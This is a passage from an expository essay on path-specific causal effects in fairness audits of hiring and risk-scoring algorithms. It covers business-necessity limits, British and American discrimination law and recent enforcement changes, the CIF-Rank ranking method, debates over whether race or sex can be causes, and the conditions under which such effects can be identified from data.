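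### Business necessity

All these approaches limit effects only along the disallowed paths. If the employer raised the reward for experience from 20 points to 40, the effect through experience would double from 2.0 to 4.0, and all of it would still count as explained.

Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2024), propose a limit. They collect the allowed paths in a "business necessity set", named after the defence available to American employers. For a path π outside the set, the effect on the score must be zero. For a path inside it, the effect on the score must equal the effect on the outcome that the score is meant to predict:

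PSE_π on the score = PSE_π on the outcome

Suppose a score predicts new employees' appraisal marks. If greater experience raises the average appraisal mark of c+ members by 1 point, the predicted marks may also differ by 1 point along this path, but not by 2.

The rule connects two standards of fairness. If the business necessity set is empty, the result is statistical parity. If it contains every path, the result is predictive parity, under which people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. By a known theorem, both can hold only when the outcome is unrelated to the protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim present them as the two ends of a range, where the choice of allowed paths determines the position between them.

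Plečko and Bareinboim tested the rule on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They supposed that a court had allowed differences due to age and sex, but not the direct effect of race or its effect through criminal history and the current charge. The direct effect raised the rate of high-risk predictions by 6 percentage points (margin of error 3), and the effect through criminal history and the charge raised it by 7.7 points (margin of error 1.5). Both should have been zero, so the tool failed. Plečko and Bareinboim say that their choice of allowed paths was arbitrary. If the court had also allowed the path through criminal history and the charge, its effect on predictions would have been compared with its effect on actual reoffending, which was 5.1 points, and the excess would have been 2.6 points instead of 7.7.

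The method requires a trustworthy outcome measure. Police decide whom to watch and arrest, so the 5.1 points may reflect unequal treatment, and Plečko and Bareinboim read them as a sign of bias in the real world. Employers often have no better measure of performance than supervisors' ratings. The rule also requires equality, so an employer who gave experience less weight to narrow the gap would fail it. Disparate-impact law sets no minimum gap, and a claimant can even win by showing that the employer could have used an equally effective practice with a smaller one.

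### Where the scheme and the law diverge

The standard scheme identifies direct discrimination with the direct arrow, but British courts have applied the term more widely. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, decided in 1990 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, the council let people of pensionable age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but he had to pay 75 pence and she did not, because men reached pensionable age at 65 and women at 60. In a causal graph, sex affects pension status and pension status affects the price, with no arrow from sex to price. The standard scheme would classify the difference as either indirect discrimination or an explained difference. The judges held, by three votes to two, that it was direct discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

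This classification matters because an employer in Britain can defend indirect discrimination as proportionate but has no general defence of justification for direct sex discrimination. To follow the British rule, an auditor would have to treat any mediator that coincides exactly with the protected attribute as the attribute itself. Postcode in the employer example does not meet that condition, since 30% of c− live in affluent areas.

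In the United States, motive can also turn an apparently indirect path into direct discrimination. An employer who selects by postcode to keep out Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though race affects the decision only through a mediator. A causal graph shows which variables influence a decision but not why someone chose to use them.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled that claimants in indirect discrimination cases do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. Older and ethnic minority staff had failed a promotion test more often than others, and nobody could say why. A path-based audit could show that the gap arose at the test, but the auditor would have no known mediator between group and test result to label as allowed or disallowed.

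An American disparate-impact case under Title VII has traditionally had three stages (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The claimant must first show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

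Path-specific effects are most useful at the first stage, where they can separate the contribution of one criterion from those of the others. Labeling experience an allowed mediator assumes that the employer would succeed at the second stage. The third stage concerns a formula that the employer has not adopted. Suppose a work-sample test would predict performance as well as years of experience do, with a smaller difference between the groups. An employer who kept using experience could then lose, even though experience is relevant to the job. To check whether such a test meets these conditions, the auditor would need data on it as well as the existing scores.

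### American enforcement since April 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

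The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 went further, by proposing a new reading of Title VII. According to Knappenberger, the department argued that the EEOC's guidelines created liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and pressed employers to make decisions by race. It proposed three changes:

- Courts should presume that workplace requirements are related to the job, and an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful.
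- Claimants should have to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and not external factors or other practices.
- Any alternative that claimants suggest should have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

Under this reading, nearly every mediator would be allowed unless a claimant could show that using it was irrational. The demand for proof of causation might make path-specific effects more useful, because they separate the effect of one practice from that of another. But "external factors" could also cover unequal schooling, as in *Griggs*. If courts excluded differences that arose before the application, they would remove most of what indirect discrimination has traditionally covered.

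On 21 July the EEOC voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger private employers count their staff by race and sex, and invited comments until 24 August. In *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, Morrissette (2026) urged readers to object. Without these counts, outsiders will find it harder to detect the gap between groups that a disparate-impact claim starts from. In August the Federal Trade Commission also retreated from disparate impact (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*).

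The EEOC has revoked its Obama-era guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. Whether a path through the mediator of a criminal record counts as discrimination is especially contentious, because differences in policing can affect who has a record. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, which the employment law firm Littler (2026) describes as part of a general decline.

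Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and it remains law, so private claimants can still sue. The courts may narrow it, though. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case centred on disparate-impact liability is on its way to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.

### Ranking everyone as a member of one group

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) introduces CIF-Rank, a method that shows how labeling a mediator as allowed or disallowed changes an actual ranking. The method works with combinations of attributes, such as being a Black woman, because a ranking can be balanced by sex and by race and still leave out Black women. A mediator can also be allowed for one attribute and disallowed for another.

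They call a ranking counterfactually fair if a person's chance of landing in any given position does not depend on the group to which we assign them. For every position k and every pair of groups c and c′,

P(rank of S(c) = k | X = x, C = c) = P(rank of S(c′) = k | X = x, C = c)

To produce such a ranking, they proceed in three steps.

1. Estimate from the data how group membership affects the mediator, and how group and mediator together affect the score. Record each person's residuals, e_X and e_S, which are the differences between the actual values and those the equations predict.
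2. Recalculate every score as if everyone belonged to the same reference group, c′. Yang and colleagues use the most disadvantaged combination.
3. Sort people by the recalculated scores.

The label enters at the second step. If the mediator is allowed, each person keeps their actual value x. If it is disallowed, the method replaces x with the value predicted for the reference group plus the person's own residual:

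- allowed: S′ = f_S(c′, x) + e_S
- disallowed: S′ = f_S(c′, f_X(c′) + e_X) + e_S

#### The moving company

The first test uses 2,000 simulated applicants to a moving company. Men can lift 1 unit more than women on the simulation's scale, and each unit adds 0.8 to the qualification score. Being a man directly adds another 0.12, and being white adds 0.08. Race does not affect lifting. Sex therefore shifts the score by 0.92 points, and whether 0.80 of those points count as discrimination depends on how lifting ability is labeled.

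White men made up 40% of the applicants but took 62% to 64% of the places in the top 50, 100 and 200. White women made up 23% and took 6%. When Yang and colleagues allowed differences in lifting ability to affect the ranking, white men's share of the places fell to just above their share of the applicants, while Black men's was about 1.5 times theirs. Women still ranked behind men because they could lift less. Because race affected only the score in this simulation, a perfect correction should have selected Black and white men at the same rate, so the difference suggests sampling error or overcorrection.

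In theory, treating lifting as disallowed should bring every group close to its share of applicants, because the corrected scores no longer depend on group. In the experiment, however, the ranking was less proportional than when lifting was allowed. Based on their results for a machine-learned ranker, Yang and colleagues suspect that women were selected at higher rates when lifting was disallowed, which may explain the difference. They consider it more reasonable to treat lifting as allowed for this job.

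In a variant of the simulation, Black applicants can lift 0.1 units more. This gains them 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 points, which is exactly what they lose through direct discrimination. An auditor who disallowed both paths and looked only at their combined effect would find nothing wrong, because the two effects cancel. Allowing the lifting path would reveal the 0.08 points of direct discrimination, so classifying a path as allowed can count against the employer.

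#### COMPAS

The second test ranks 4,162 defendants from Broward County by their COMPAS scores, from low risk to high, as if to decide whom to release or help first. All had been arrested before, and the number of prior arrests is the mediator. Black men made up 59% of the defendants but held only 46% to 49% of the first 500, 1,000 and 1,500 places. White men made up 25% of the defendants and held 33% to 38% of those places.

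With prior arrests allowed, Black defendants moved up sharply and no white men remained in the first 500. When prior arrests were disallowed, on the ground that arrests reflect racial discrimination, the first 500 were all Black, though the larger selections were close to proportional. This is probably partly because COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so even a small correction moves everyone with the same score past another group at once. At the top of this list, correcting the scores made more difference than whether prior arrests were allowed. Over the whole list, both corrected rankings were less proportional than the original.

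The correction did not change the order of defendants within any group. When group membership simply adds to or subtracts from the mediator and the score, the method adjusts every score in a group by the same amount, like the 2-point bonus in the ten-applicant example, but with the aim of undoing a bias. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or sex, so an American employer who applied the method to test scores would probably break the law.

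### Who should have to justify a mediator

Yang and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should fall on approaches whose assumptions minimise intervention, such as labelling mediators as resolving. One reason to agree is that an organisation can make almost any gap disappear by declaring enough mediators legitimate.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) measures harm as the share of applicants whose decision would change if the protected attribute changed along disallowed paths only. In one of its simulations of credit applications, a model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. The measured harm was zero, because the lender had declared credit score and debt-to-income ratio admissible. Whether zero is the right answer depends on whether those two variables should be admissible.

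One proposal is for institutions to publish their causal graph, with every path marked as allowed or disallowed, before they use a model. This would stop a lender from choosing its labels after seeing the results, but the lender would still choose them. Independent experts may not settle which paths to allow either. When two of them labelled the same graph, their agreement on which paths were allowed was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed somewhat more, at 0.81, on which arrows belonged in the graph.

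The employer can also usually supply the evidence most easily, since it knows the work and can check whether movers who lift more do the job better. This was the reasoning behind *Griggs*, although the claimant first had to show that the requirement disproportionately excluded Black applicants. A presumption against every mediator would go further than the traditional law, because employers would have to defend criteria that nobody had shown to disadvantage any group.

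The case for job-related criteria is strongest for the ranking itself. When CIF-Rank treats lifting as disallowed, it ranks applicants by what they could lift if they belonged to another group. The company's customers need people who can carry their furniture now, and a mover who cannot do so safely may injure a colleague. If some applicants can lift less because of past discrimination, training may be a better remedy than a score that credits them with strength they do not have.

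Requiring employers to show that a mediator is relevant to the job is therefore reasonable, but it does not follow that employers who fail to show this must always rank people on corrected values. They could drop or change the criterion instead. A moving company that demands more strength than its heaviest loads require could lower the requirement, which would help women without recalculating anyone's ability. While the legitimacy of a criterion is in dispute, an auditor can report the result under both assumptions. In the moving-company simulation, discrimination by sex is 0.12 points if lifting ability is a legitimate criterion and 0.92 points if it is not.

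## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Calculating a path-specific effect means changing the protected attribute along chosen paths in a causal graph. Changing the race recorded in an applicant's file is easy, but it is less clear what it would mean to change a person's race. Statisticians, lawyers and philosophers have debated this since the 1980s. Some argue that race and sex cannot be causes because no experimenter could assign them. Others object that causal graphs show schooling, addresses and careers as effects of race when they are part of what race is.

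### Causes as possible treatments

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, limits causes to things that could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment. He considers three explanations for a woman doing well in an exam. If her teacher coached her, the coaching is a cause, because the teacher could have withheld it. If she studied hard, Holland is unsure, because it is hard to say how an experimenter could assign voluntary study. But he denies that being a woman can have caused her result, because sex is an attribute, and changing it would make her a different unit of study. In his view, "she did well because she is a woman" can only mean that women did better than men. By the same reasoning, race cannot affect a test result, although schooling can.

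Taken strictly, this rules out more than race and sex. Holland also finds it hard to see how school achievement could be a treatment, which would cast doubt on any causal arrow that starts from ability. An auditor of a ranking can avoid this problem by altering the marks on an application, which is easy even if changing the ability behind them is not.

Pearl and others hold that something can be a cause even if we are unable to change it, as *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains. We can still ask how other variables would respond if it did change. But we then have to say which change we mean, and Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks that race often allows too many answers rather than none. One could imagine altering a fetus's genes, an adult's appearance, the way other people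 see her, or the racial disparities of her society. Each change would have different results. A candidate who was turned down for a job last week is presumably not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since she might then never have applied.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem of timing. If people acquire their race at birth, almost everything in a job application comes afterwards. Her example is a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to find out how New York treated white men. She explains that, on the statisticians' view, it makes no sense to speak of a white Eddie Murphy, because his education, humour and speech all formed while he was living as a Black man.

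The natural direct effect seems to require a person who has lived as a member of c− but whom the employer scores as a member of c+. This is very odd as a life story, but quite ordinary if the employer has misread an application.

### Varying what the employer perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) therefore propose studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. The unit of study is the decision maker, and the treatment is the group the decision maker believes the applicant belongs to. The treatment takes effect at first perception, so the applicant's schooling and career are background. In the employer example, perceiving c− applicants as members of c+ would raise their average score by 4.6 points, which is the natural direct effect. Experiments that swap the names on résumés rely on this idea.

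Perceptions can be hard to establish in court. Kohler-Hausmann recounts a case in which the U.S. Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. An expert had hired two men to sit in parked cars, count the drivers who broke traffic laws and note which looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded the study as too subjective, and the department lost.

A more serious limitation for path-specific effects is that an employer's perception today cannot explain why an applicant went to a poor school twenty years ago. Weinberger makes this point with a graph in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. If we relabel race as "perceived race", the direct arrow still makes sense but the arrow to qualifications does not. The perceptions of teachers, landlords and earlier employers may account for the qualifications, but the graph would then need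 to include those people too. Greiner and Rubin's proposal thus gives a clear meaning to direct discrimination but not to indirect discrimination.

### Varying the mediators

Another approach is to imagine changing the mediators instead of anyone's race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend a causal reading of this kind for regression analyses. They interpret the coefficient for race as the gap in outcomes that would remain if the racial groups had the same socioeconomic status.

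Suppose a housing policy gave members of c− the same spread of postcodes as members of c+. The gap would fall from 10.6 points to 7.6, or to 5.6 if they also had as much experience. The 3.0-point drop from postcodes equals the postcode effect found by switching arrows from the c− baseline, and the remaining 5.6 points equal the direct effect found from c+, but the policy changes nobody's group.

The meaning of the remaining gap depends on when in life one equalises people's circumstances. If children had grown up with equal family incomes, the groups could still differ because of what happened to them as adults. Equalising adult incomes would also remove some of those later differences. Whichever stage one chooses, the remaining gap is the one that equal circumstances would not close, and is no longer an effect of race. In real data, part of it may come from an unrecorded qualification.

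Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which researchers can study separately. One of their designs measures how people respond to a racial cue. The other uses variation within a group. For instance, a researcher could compare applicants in the same group who have the same experience but come from affluent areas or from elsewhere. The difference would be 6 points in c− and 8 points in c+.

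Weinberger complains that this account does not explain how the elements relate to the bundle, or why some belong in it and others don't. This matters for an audit because, if postcode is an element of race, an employer who rewards an affluent postcode is rewarding part of race itself, and the 3.0 points through postcode are no longer clearly *indirect* discrimination.

### When the mediators make up the category

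Kohler-Hausmann calls her objection "theoretical, not practical", because it would stand even if someone invented a way to change a person's race. She takes a constructivist view, on which racial categories are products of history, not biology. In the United States, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing and schools gave the categories their meaning, and institutions still maintain them.

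With Hu, she applies this view to causal graphs, distinguishing causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later, but two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves a hydroxide ion instead of water.

The argument against path-specific effects of race can be set out in five steps:

1. To isolate the effect along one path, we must be able to change one causal mechanism while the others, and the meanings of the variables, stay the same. This condition is called modularity.
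2. Race is a social status, and facts about where people live, study and work partly make it up.
3. Changing something that partly makes up a status changes the status.
4. We therefore cannot alter the link between race and postcode and assume that "race" still means the same thing in the rest of the graph.
5. So the separate direct and indirect effects of race have no clear meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the argument with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and other practices. If the graph were modular, we could replace Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic and calculate the remaining effects of Catholicism as if nothing else had changed. They argue that sex raises the same problem, because part of its current meaning is that mathematics is "a male-y thing". Asking how a university would treat women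 if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics is therefore asking about a different society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also compare sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and unkind, but nobody would pass a discrimination law about it, because earlobes do not affect people's schooling, careers or standing. If they did, we would worry about earlobe discrimination. They conclude that discrimination along the direct path is wrong because of the facts that graphs place on the indirect paths.

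If race is made up of social features, an employer can act on race by acting on one of those features. Kohler-Hausmann mentions the American sentencing rules that treated crack cocaine 100 times as severely as powder. Many courts held that the public image of crack as a "black drug" was irrelevant to whether the rules were intentionally discriminatory. A path-based analysis would place the type of drug on an indirect path. On her view, one must first ask what punishing that drug means in a society where people associate it with one race, and then whether it is fair. Acting on such a feature is not automatically wrong, but deciding whether it is wrong in a given case requires a moral theory as well as a graph.

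Path-specific methods cover more kinds of discrimination than a test of the direct effect alone. But the analyst still changes race at the top of a causal diagram and traces the effects down, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) pointed out.

### The argument applied to postcodes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to inferring what the category does in society at large from people who have the same postcode and experience but belong to different groups. They do not deny that such people exist. In the employer example, 8% of c+ applicants and 35% of c− applicants have neither an affluent postcode nor experience. Similarly, plenty of Catholics skip Mass, and it is easy to tell a decision maker about one.

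Given this concession, the direct effect of a particular ranker is still meaningful. An auditor can change the group field in one file without changing where anyone lives or what membership of c+ means, so the 4.6 points do not depend on imagining a different society.

The housing forecast is more vulnerable to the constructivist objection, which gives a good reason not to treat its figure of 5.6 points as a prediction. That figure, calculated after equalising postcodes and experience, depends on the employer continuing to add 4 points for membership of c+ and 2 more in affluent areas. If recruiters favour c+ because they associate it with wealth and good addresses, ending segregation could weaken that preference. A fixed formula would not change in response, but recruiters might, and so might a model trained on their later decisions.

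A weaker version of the constructivists' point applies to the example, because the value of an affluent postcode depends on who lives there. A causal graph can represent this dependence.

It is also easier to accept that beliefs partly make someone Catholic than that an address partly makes someone Black, since moving house does not change a person's ancestry. But the boundary is not completely firm. Kohler-Hausmann cites research by Saperstein and Penner, who found that the race others assign to an American can change over time, and that successful people become more likely to be classified as white. If the applicant's career influenced whoever filled in the group field, an arrow runs from experience to C, and the graph of the employer example is wrong.

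Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal graphs with diagrams of the features that constitute a category such as race or sex. But they do not say how to determine which features those are, so an auditor could not yet tell whether such a diagram should include postcode and leave out experience.

### Signals of a social status

Many defenders of causal models have answered what *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) calls the "modularity problem" by requiring modularity only of some feature associated with race. In Weinberger's version, this feature is a signal S, such as a name, that reliably tracks the person's category C. The experimenter changes S from the value it has, given the person's category, to the value it would have if the category were different. If the outcome Y changes, C affects Y through S.

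Ordinary interventions cut a variable off from its causes. Researchers who manipulate a signal of race, such as a name, instead copy the association between names and race in the outside world, because they could learn nothing about racial discrimination from names chosen without regard to what they convey about race. Researchers can also study the effect of blocking a signal. Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops in daylight and after dark, assuming that police officers cannot see a driver's race at night.

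Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss the hierarchy. Weinberger agrees, but replies that one could still give a Non-Royal a cape and a stick to find out whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently. The test would show whether status affected how the pedestrians behaved, and if it did not, a person's claim of discrimination would be much weaker. The test would not explain the hierarchy or show that it is wrong.

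A status that society created can still be distinct from its signals. For example, the high value of an authentic painting is a social convention. We cannot turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but we can list an original as a forgery and see how the bids change. Buyers respond to the label because they care about authenticity.

Choosing the right signal can still require a moral or legal judgement. Suppose an employer dismisses a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would keep her job, so that comparison suggests sex discrimination. A woman married to a woman would also lose hers, so that comparison suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Weinberger accepts that we cannot choose between the comparisons using facts about the individual. He also sets redlining aside as a harder problem, so his account does not explain what it means for race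 to affect where people live.

A signal may also fail to change how a recruiter perceives an applicant's social identity. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, recommends measuring the contrast in perceived identity instead of relying on race as coded in the data. Suppose that a new name leads half of all recruiters to see an applicant as c+ instead of c−, and that the average score rises by 2 points. If the name affects scores only by changing perceived identity, the effect among those recruiters is 4 points.

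### What else a name conveys

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) returned to the debate with *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, which disputes the idea that the effect of perceived race is the same thing as disparate treatment. Although they think discrimination can be tested, they argue that every test assumes a theory of what race is and another of what fair treatment requires, and that researchers rarely state either. They also argue that perceiving someone's race shapes how one perceives the person's other features.

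In the employer example, suppose an application gives experience but no postcode, and the recruiter guesses the address from group averages. Changing the name from one typical of c− to one typical of c+ then raises the assumed chance of an affluent postcode from 30% to 80%. The score rises by 8.6 points instead of 4.6, because the name has changed the recruiter's beliefs about both group and address. A researcher could prevent this by printing the postcode on every application. But if recruiters really do guess addresses from names, 8.6 points is the better measure of their behaviour.

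Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides have made the same mistake, which is to assume that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. In his framework, a decision maker *i* responds to a file with racial value z and other features **v**. A race effect is any contrast of the form

yᵢ(1, **v**) − yᵢ(0, **v′**)

where **v** and **v′** may be the same or different. At one extreme, the two racial conditions have identical distributions of other features. At the other, each has the features typical of its own group. In between, the researcher holds some features fixed and lets others vary.

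For the employer, with 1 for c+ and 0 for c−, these choices give three answers:

| Features that vary with group | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| None (both groups have c− features) | 4.6 |
| Postcode | 8.6 |
| Postcode and experience | 10.6 |

All three are causal because they describe how the same employer would respond to different files. None of them requires that group membership caused anyone's address. On the worry about mismatched profiles, Leavitt replies that a file pairing one race with features typical of another is "atypical, not ill-defined", since descent, rather than those features, determines membership.

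Whether a study holds other traits equal or lets them vary with ethnicity can change its finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters favour a candidate of their own ethnicity. He found no detectable preference when he held all else equal, but a positive one when he let the candidates' other traits vary with ethnicity. In France, researchers tried to isolate religion by comparing a Senegalese Muslim applicant with a Senegalese Christian one. The comparison is clear, but the public argument is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

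Leavitt's framework counters the claim that only all-else-equal comparisons are possible, but it does not determine which comparison measures discrimination. The figure of 10.6 includes points for relevant experience, which an auditor who regards experience as a legitimate ground would not attribute to discrimination. Choosing which features to hold fixed raises the same dispute as labelling mediators.

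### What an auditor can report

A scoring program is modular even if society is not, because its formula accepts any combination of group, postcode and experience, and an auditor can change one entry without affecting the rest. The direct effect of 4.6 points therefore has a clear meaning, whatever race is, as do the 6 points that an affluent postcode adds for a c− applicant.

The 3.0 points through postcode can also be interpreted without assuming that group membership caused people's addresses. They are those 6 points multiplied by 0.5, the difference between the groups' shares in affluent areas. The auditor can test how the program responds to a postcode and can count where people live. The result measures how much the use of postcodes raises the average score when c− addresses are replaced by c+ ones. The auditor cannot establish this way that a particular woman from c− would have lived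 in an affluent area had she belonged to c+.

Changing the group field is uninformative if the program does not use it, because the effect will be zero even if the program responds to names or schools that reveal race. The auditor then has to decide which entries are signals of race and which are separate mediators. Weinberger notes that when an employer identifies race from a name, a graph can represent this either as a direct arrow from race to the decision or as a path through a variable for the name. The choice of graph does not change what the employer did, so an auditor should not reclassify direct discrimination as indirect merely because the name has its own node.

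An arrow from race to schooling raises the older difficulty in full, because "if she had been white" might mean different parents, a different school district or a country without segregation, and her education could differ in each case. In *Griggs*, the segregated school system was a more definite cause of the gap in diplomas than race, because it is clearer what would have had to be different. It also counts as a cause under Holland's rule, since a state can change its schools.

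A claim of indirect discrimination may not require treating race or sex as a cause. After *Essop*, British claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group, and an auditor can measure how much a diploma requirement contributes to a gap without deciding whether race caused the difference in schooling. Methods that recalculate an applicant's qualifications as if she belonged to another group, including CIF-Rank when a mediator is disallowed, do require treating race or sex as a cause, because their corrected rankings depend on a definite answer to what her education or experience would have been.

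## When the effects can be recovered from data

Records of past decisions contain each applicant's actual group, postcode, experience and score, but a path-specific effect also depends on scores that nobody received. The postcode effect in the employer example requires the average of S(c−, R(c+), X(c−)), the score applicants would get if they had the postcodes they would have had in c+ but everything else stayed as in c−. Identification means showing that such an average can be computed from the distribution of the observed data. This requires assumptions about how the data were generated, which more data of the same kind cannot replace. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) warns that estimates of path-specific effects rely crucially on such assumptions and are often biased.

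### The assumptions

The causal graph has to be correct. In the version of the employer example where postcode affects experience, an auditor who left out that arrow would attribute 2.0 points to experience alone, although those points also pass through postcode. The data could reveal that something was missing, because within each group people in affluent areas would have more experience than others. But the same pattern would appear if experience affected postcode, so it doesn't show which way the arrow points.

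Recovering the effects also requires that no unmeasured variable influence more than one of the protected attribute, the mediators and the score. The Berkeley admissions case shows how such a variable could lead to a wrong conclusion. Within departments, men and women had similar chances of admission, so the original investigators rejected the charge of unfairness. But suppose women needed more determination than men to apply to an engineering department. The women who applied might then be stronger candidates on average, in which case equal admission rates would conceal discrimination against them.

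*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) allows for a hidden common cause of department choice and admission. Even with such a cause, data from a university that made no direct use of sex must satisfy certain inequalities. The Berkeley data satisfy them, so they are compatible with a direct effect of zero, but they do not prove it, because data from a university that discriminated directly could satisfy the same inequalities.

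The remaining assumption is independence between different imagined worlds. The postcode a person would have as a member of c+, R(c+), must be unrelated to the experience she would have as a member of c−, X(c−), and neither can be related to the score S(c−, r, x) she would get with a given postcode and experience. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) lists a condition of this kind among the standard requirements for studying mediators.

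The independence assumption fails if, for example, group membership affects schooling, and schooling affects both experience and the recruiter's impression. A person has the same talents whichever group she is in, so the schooling she would get in one group resembles what she would get in the other. Her experience in one world is therefore related to her score in the other. If all such variables are in the graph, researchers usually justify independence by assuming that each variable depends on its parents and its own chance term, which is unrelated to the other chance terms. No experiment can check this across worlds, because even an experimenter who could assign people to groups at random would see each person in only one group.

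Some researchers avoid the assumption by changing the question. To define an *interventional* effect, they give each person a postcode drawn at random from those of c+ members, instead of the postcode she herself would have had. *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* lists such randomised effects alongside the natural ones. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead splits a cause into components that each act through different arrows. In hiring, one component might be the group entry that the recruiter reads. This approach involves no counterfactuals that combine different worlds, and future randomised trials could test it.

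### The identifying formula

With these assumptions, the average for the postcode effect becomes something we can calculate. We start by splitting it up according to the postcode r and experience x that people would have:

E[S(c−, R(c+), X(c−))] = Σ E[S(c−, r, x) | R(c+) = r, X(c−) = x] · P(R(c+) = r, X(c−) = x)

Independence between worlds lets us drop the condition after the bar and separate the joint probability:

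= Σ E[S(c−, r, x)] · P(R(c+) = r) · P(X(c−) = x)

If there are no hidden common causes, the postcodes people would have as members of c+ have the same distribution as the postcodes that c+ members actually have. The same goes for experience in c−, and for the scores of c− members with a given profile. Every term is now observable:

= Σ μ(c−, r, x) · P(r | c+) · P(x | c−)

With 80% of people in affluent areas and 50% with experience, the average is 50 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 64.8. Subtracting the c− average of 61.8 leaves the postcode effect of 3.0 points.

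Zhang and colleagues give the general recipe, which follows work by Shpitser. The children of C are the variables to which its arrows lead directly. We divide them into a set A, whose arrows from C begin a chosen path, and a set B, whose arrows do not. Then we write out the product of probabilities for the whole graph, putting c+ into the factors for A and c− into those for B. Variables that are not children of C keep their usual factors:

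E[S(c+ along π, c− elsewhere)] = Σ s · ∏ P(a | c+, other parents) · ∏ P(b | c−, other parents) · ∏ P(o | parents)

The three products run over A, B and the remaining variables, and the sum runs over all values of everything except C. For the direct effect, A contains only the score. If **q** again stands for a profile, the recipe gives

NDE(c+, c−) = Σ [ μ(c+, **q**) − μ(c−, **q**) ] · P(**q** | c−)

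In words, we compare the scores of members of the two groups who have the same profile, and weight each comparison by how common the profile is in c−. This requires overlap, since we cannot learn μ(c+, **q**) from past decisions if no member of c+ has profile **q**.

### The recanting witness

The recipe fails when one child of C belongs to both sets. Suppose the graph has the path C → Z₁ → Z₂ → S and an extra arrow Z₁ → S, and we want the effect along the longer path only. Z₁ might be postcode and Z₂ experience. The arrow from C to Z₁ begins the chosen path, so we must set c to c+ in the factor P(z₁ | c). But the same arrow also begins the unchosen path C → Z₁ → S, which requires c− in that factor, and c can take only one value there.

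A chosen path runs from C through Z₁ to the score, but another path from Z₁ to the score is not chosen. Avin and colleagues call Z₁ a recanting witness because it behaves as if C had one value along the first path and another along the second, like a witness who changes their story. To calculate the effect, we would need to know how often each combination of Z₁(c+) and Z₁(c−) occurs in the same person. Data and experiments give the distribution of each separately, but never their joint distribution.

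Their proof uses two models that agree in every possible experiment. All variables are 0 or 1, and there are three equally common types of people, who differ in how Z₁ responds to C:

| Type | First model: Z₁ under c− | Z₁ under c+ | Second model: Z₁ under c− | Z₁ under c+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, Z₁ equals 1 for two-thirds of people under c− and for one-third under c+. Z₂ copies Z₁. S equals 1 if Z₁ or Z₂ does, or if a fair coin lands heads. When every arrow carries c−, S equals 1 with probability 5/6 in both models.

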